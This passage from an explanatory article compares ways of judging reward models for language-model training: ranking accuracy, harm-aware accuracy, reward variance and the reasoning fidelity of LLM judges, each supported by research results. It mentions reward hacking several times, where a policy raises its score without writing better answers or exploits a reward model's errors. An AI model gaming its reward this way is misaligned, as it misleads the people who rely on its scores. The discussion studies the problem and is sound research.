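*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the answers more directly. The researchers trained several reward models for the same policy, Pythia-2.8B, and varied how many of the training pairs contained the policy's own answers. A reward model trained only on the policy's answers correctly ranked 66.0% of such pairs and 63.0% of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other language models. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback correctly ranked 58.7% of the policy's pairs and 76.2% of the UltraFeedback pairs. A developer who tested both only on UltraFeedback would choose the second, which scored 13 points higher. But reward models like the second trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher scores without writing better answers.

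A test should also resemble the reward model's task. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on more than 18,000 pairs and on lists in which the model has to score one good answer above several worse ones. Results on the lists tracked best-of-N performance more closely than results on the pairs. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and in a sample it agreed with human annotators on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs.

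### Errors that do unequal harm

Accuracy counts every misranked pair as one error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of an error on training depends on how often the policy writes the answer and how its reward compares with the average. In the simplest version of their model, each possible answer has a logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability. Training changes it at this rate:

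change in logit = probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

One of the simulations had five possible answers. The table shows the first push that training gives each answer, both with the true rewards and with a faulty reward model that gives the mediocre answer the lowest reward.

| Answer | Initial probability | True reward | Push | Faulty reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
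| Excellent | 5% | 1.0 | +0.05 | 1.0 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Bad (three answers, each) | 15% | −1.0 | −0.15 | −1.0 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the policy's average reward is 0, and the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the excellent one's because the policy produces it ten times as often. The policy soon produces the mediocre answer almost every time and then improves very slowly. With the faulty rewards, the average is −0.9 and only the excellent answer's logit rises, so the policy learns to produce it sooner.

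The faulty reward model trains the policy faster than the true rewards do, even though it is much less accurate. Seven of the ten possible pairs contain answers of unequal quality. The faulty model ranks the excellent answer correctly in four of these pairs but ties the mediocre answer with a bad one in the other three. If ties count as errors, its accuracy is 57%, compared with 100% for the true rewards.

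Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, exactly calculated training updates, and answers that share no features. When excellent and mediocre answers are similar, learning to write one can make the other more likely, and the delay may disappear.

Their analysis divides errors into three groups:

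| Error in the reward model | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write the bad answer |
| A common bad answer gets a middling reward | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| An answer gets a wrong reward that is still below the policy's average | Usually benign: training makes the answer less likely anyway |
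| An answer the policy almost never writes gets a wrong reward | Benign: the answer has little influence on training |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low reward | Sometimes beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

Withholding reward from mediocre answers can help or hurt training. Shang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb and putting the words in alphabetical order. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. When they rewarded only answers that satisfied both constraints, the model learned both in about half of the runs. In the other half it learned neither, probably because it rarely wrote a fully correct answer.

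### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to modify ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a misranking as correct if every rejected answer scores below the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt, which they estimate from ten samples. Suppose the chosen answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. If the policy's answers average 0.9, training will make the rejected answer less likely despite the misranking, so the pair counts as correct. If they average 0.4, the pair counts as an error. Harm-aware accuracy is therefore never lower than ordinary accuracy, and it can differ between policies for the same reward model.

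To test the measure, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, replaced people in providing the preference labels and scoring the language models before and after training. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the improvement in ArmoRM's score, calculated from the published results for individual reward models.

| Policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on the training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on the training prompts |
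|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.24 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.40 | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.89 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy was a better predictor than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies, but hardly better for OLMo and no better for Qwen. The Qwen policy had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so its own answers probably scored too low for many misrankings to count as harmless. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation is significantly different from zero at the 5% level only if it is above about 0.56 or below about −0.56. No value in the last two columns reaches that level, so the improvement is promising but uncertain. Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to generate, but this did not consistently help.

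Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was the worst predictor for all four policies, even though ArmoRM relabelled the pairs to keep the standard of judgment the same. This supports testing a reward model on prompts like those in the training set.

Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was the most accurate of the 13 reward models on the training prompts. A developer who chose it would have lost 26% of the best available improvement for the larger Llama policy, 18% for the smaller one, 16% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have led to the best reward model for both Llama policies, but for OLMo it would have lost 22%, compared with 16% for ordinary accuracy.

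No single accuracy figure can show how well a reward model will train every policy. The small internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, the sixth best of the 13. It improved OLMo more than any other reward model did, but it made the smaller Llama policy so much worse that a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained version to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons. The reward model and the test pairs were the same in both cases, so an accuracy that ignores the policy could not have predicted both outcomes. Harm-aware accuracy does take the policy into account, but it was 85.0% for the Llama policy, so it didn't predict the poor result either.

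### The gaps between scores

In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always an optimal choice. In training, how much each answer changes the policy depends on how far its reward is from the average. If the policy's answers all get nearly the same reward, training has little effect even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared difference between the reward for each of the policy's answers to a prompt and the mean reward for that prompt. Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the reward variance is 0.67 for the first and 0.0067 for the second.

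Their first theorem sets a minimum on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. This minimum grows in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 100 times smaller, the minimum time is about 4.6 times as long. The limit applies to any reward used to judge the policy, including the true reward, because a policy that hardly changes can hardly improve by any measure.

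A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. One ranks all possible answers correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, so training can take arbitrarily long. The other scores one good answer far above the rest and gets almost every other pair wrong. With n possible answers, the good answer appears in n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the accuracy can be as low as 2/n, or 0.2% if there are 1,000 answers. Training with this second model is still fast if the policy already writes the good answer sometimes. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accurate reward models are bad for training.

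Rescaling the scores solves part of this problem. In the example with three answers, multiplying the second model's scores by ten makes the two reward models identical, and developers usually put scores on a common scale before training. Rescaling doesn't help if a reward model separates most answers well but gives almost equal scores to those of one particular policy. GRPO should reduce this problem too, since it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. But when the real differences are tiny, this division also magnifies random errors in the scores.

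In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale and used ArmoRM as the true reward. They compared five ordinary reward models with a version of ArmoRM whose scores they had compressed without changing the order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
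| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the ordinary reward models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

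After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, while accuracy on UltraFeedback had a correlation of −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have low variance. The other five rank in the same order by accuracy on the policy's own answers as by variance. The only evidence that variance matters separately from accuracy therefore comes from the two versions of ArmoRM, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not that it is common among reward models in use.

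High variance isn't sufficient either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but its accuracy was low, so the gains in true reward weren't equally large. The best reward model also differed between policies, as a third theorem predicts, because a reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's.

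### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

An LLM judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who is upset after freezing during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a cold one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list, which makes it easier to read. This choice counts as correct when accuracy is measured, but a policy trained with such a judge may learn to write more lists instead of showing more sympathy.

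Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose stated reasons don't match a reference explanation. They compared two judges that had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
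| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The policy earned a reward of +1 when the judge preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer, and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy also kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but with RRM-32B as the judge, the policy's results on the same tests collapsed.

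This comparison has only two judges, and they differ in more than the reasons they give. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have helped, given what Malik and colleagues found about lineage. A language model's stated reason may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

A second experiment controls for more of these differences. Lai and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge from the same starting model and on the same data. One earned a reward for every correct verdict, the other only for correct verdicts with matching reasons. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of the three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, however, the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons was 44.6% for the first judge and 34.6% for the second. The policy trained with the second judge averaged 59.7 on eight tests, compared with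 57.6 for the other policy. It scored higher on six but lower on multi-step conversations and on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions.

Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

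Grading the judges' reasons depends heavily on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote the reference explanations, usually after being shown which answer was supposed to win, and then decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. A judge that gives a different but valid reason can therefore fail. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's decisions with human ones on 53 verdicts and found an F1 of 0.904, but all 53 came from one judge and one dataset. Gemini's own rate of wrong reasons, 1.6% to 5.6%, is weak evidence of its quality because its reasons were compared with explanations it had written itself.

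Lai and colleagues also propose a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which a judge gives both the right verdict and a matching reason. RRM-32B scores 30.6% on HelpSteer3, or 0.747 × (1 − 0.590). Across the judges they used for training, the fidelity score correlated with the policy's average result at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy correlated with it at only 0.22 to 0.38.

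Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B, the one judge that combined decent accuracy with very poor reasons. Among the other six judges, the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score still does better, but accuracy is a reasonable guide for these six. The fidelity score can't be applied to reward models that output only a number, because they give no reasons to check.

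### The case for accuracy

Accuracy remains useful because it is easy to measure. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on an average reward model with 8 billion parameters, whereas a training experiment requires at least one separate run for each reward model, and often several. Measuring accuracy also requires only human labels and the reward model's outputs. Reward variance and harm-aware accuracy require samples from the policy, and the fidelity score requires reference explanations and a capable grader.

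Accuracy can also screen out bad reward models. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the three reward models that scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2 produced policies that averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The nine models of the same kind that scored higher all produced policies that averaged 59.5 or more. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary for successful training but not sufficient.

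A reward model can score poorly on RewardBench 2 and still be useful, so a minimum score would exclude some useful models along with some harmful ones. A cutoff of 40 would have excluded internlm2-1_8b-reward, which scored 39.0 and ruined one of Shang and colleagues' policies. It would also have excluded RM-Gemma-2B, which scored 30.6 but gave the second-largest improvement of 13 reward models for both OLMo and the larger Llama policy.

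Accuracy matters more the longer training lasts. A less accurate reward model may produce faster gains at first, but the policy has more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors as training continues. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually changed less to reach a given level of true reward, which helps preserve the abilities they had before training.

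Several of the failures above are reasons to keep measuring accuracy, but on better pairs. The reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but trained Pythia badly had low accuracy on Pythia's own answers, so a test on those answers would have identified them. Collecting human labels for each new policy costs more than downloading a benchmark, but far less than training a policy with every candidate reward model.

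For best-of-N sampling, a developer can reasonably start with the reward model that scores highest on a suitable benchmark. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend taking a high-scoring reward model's training data and settings and applying them to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.
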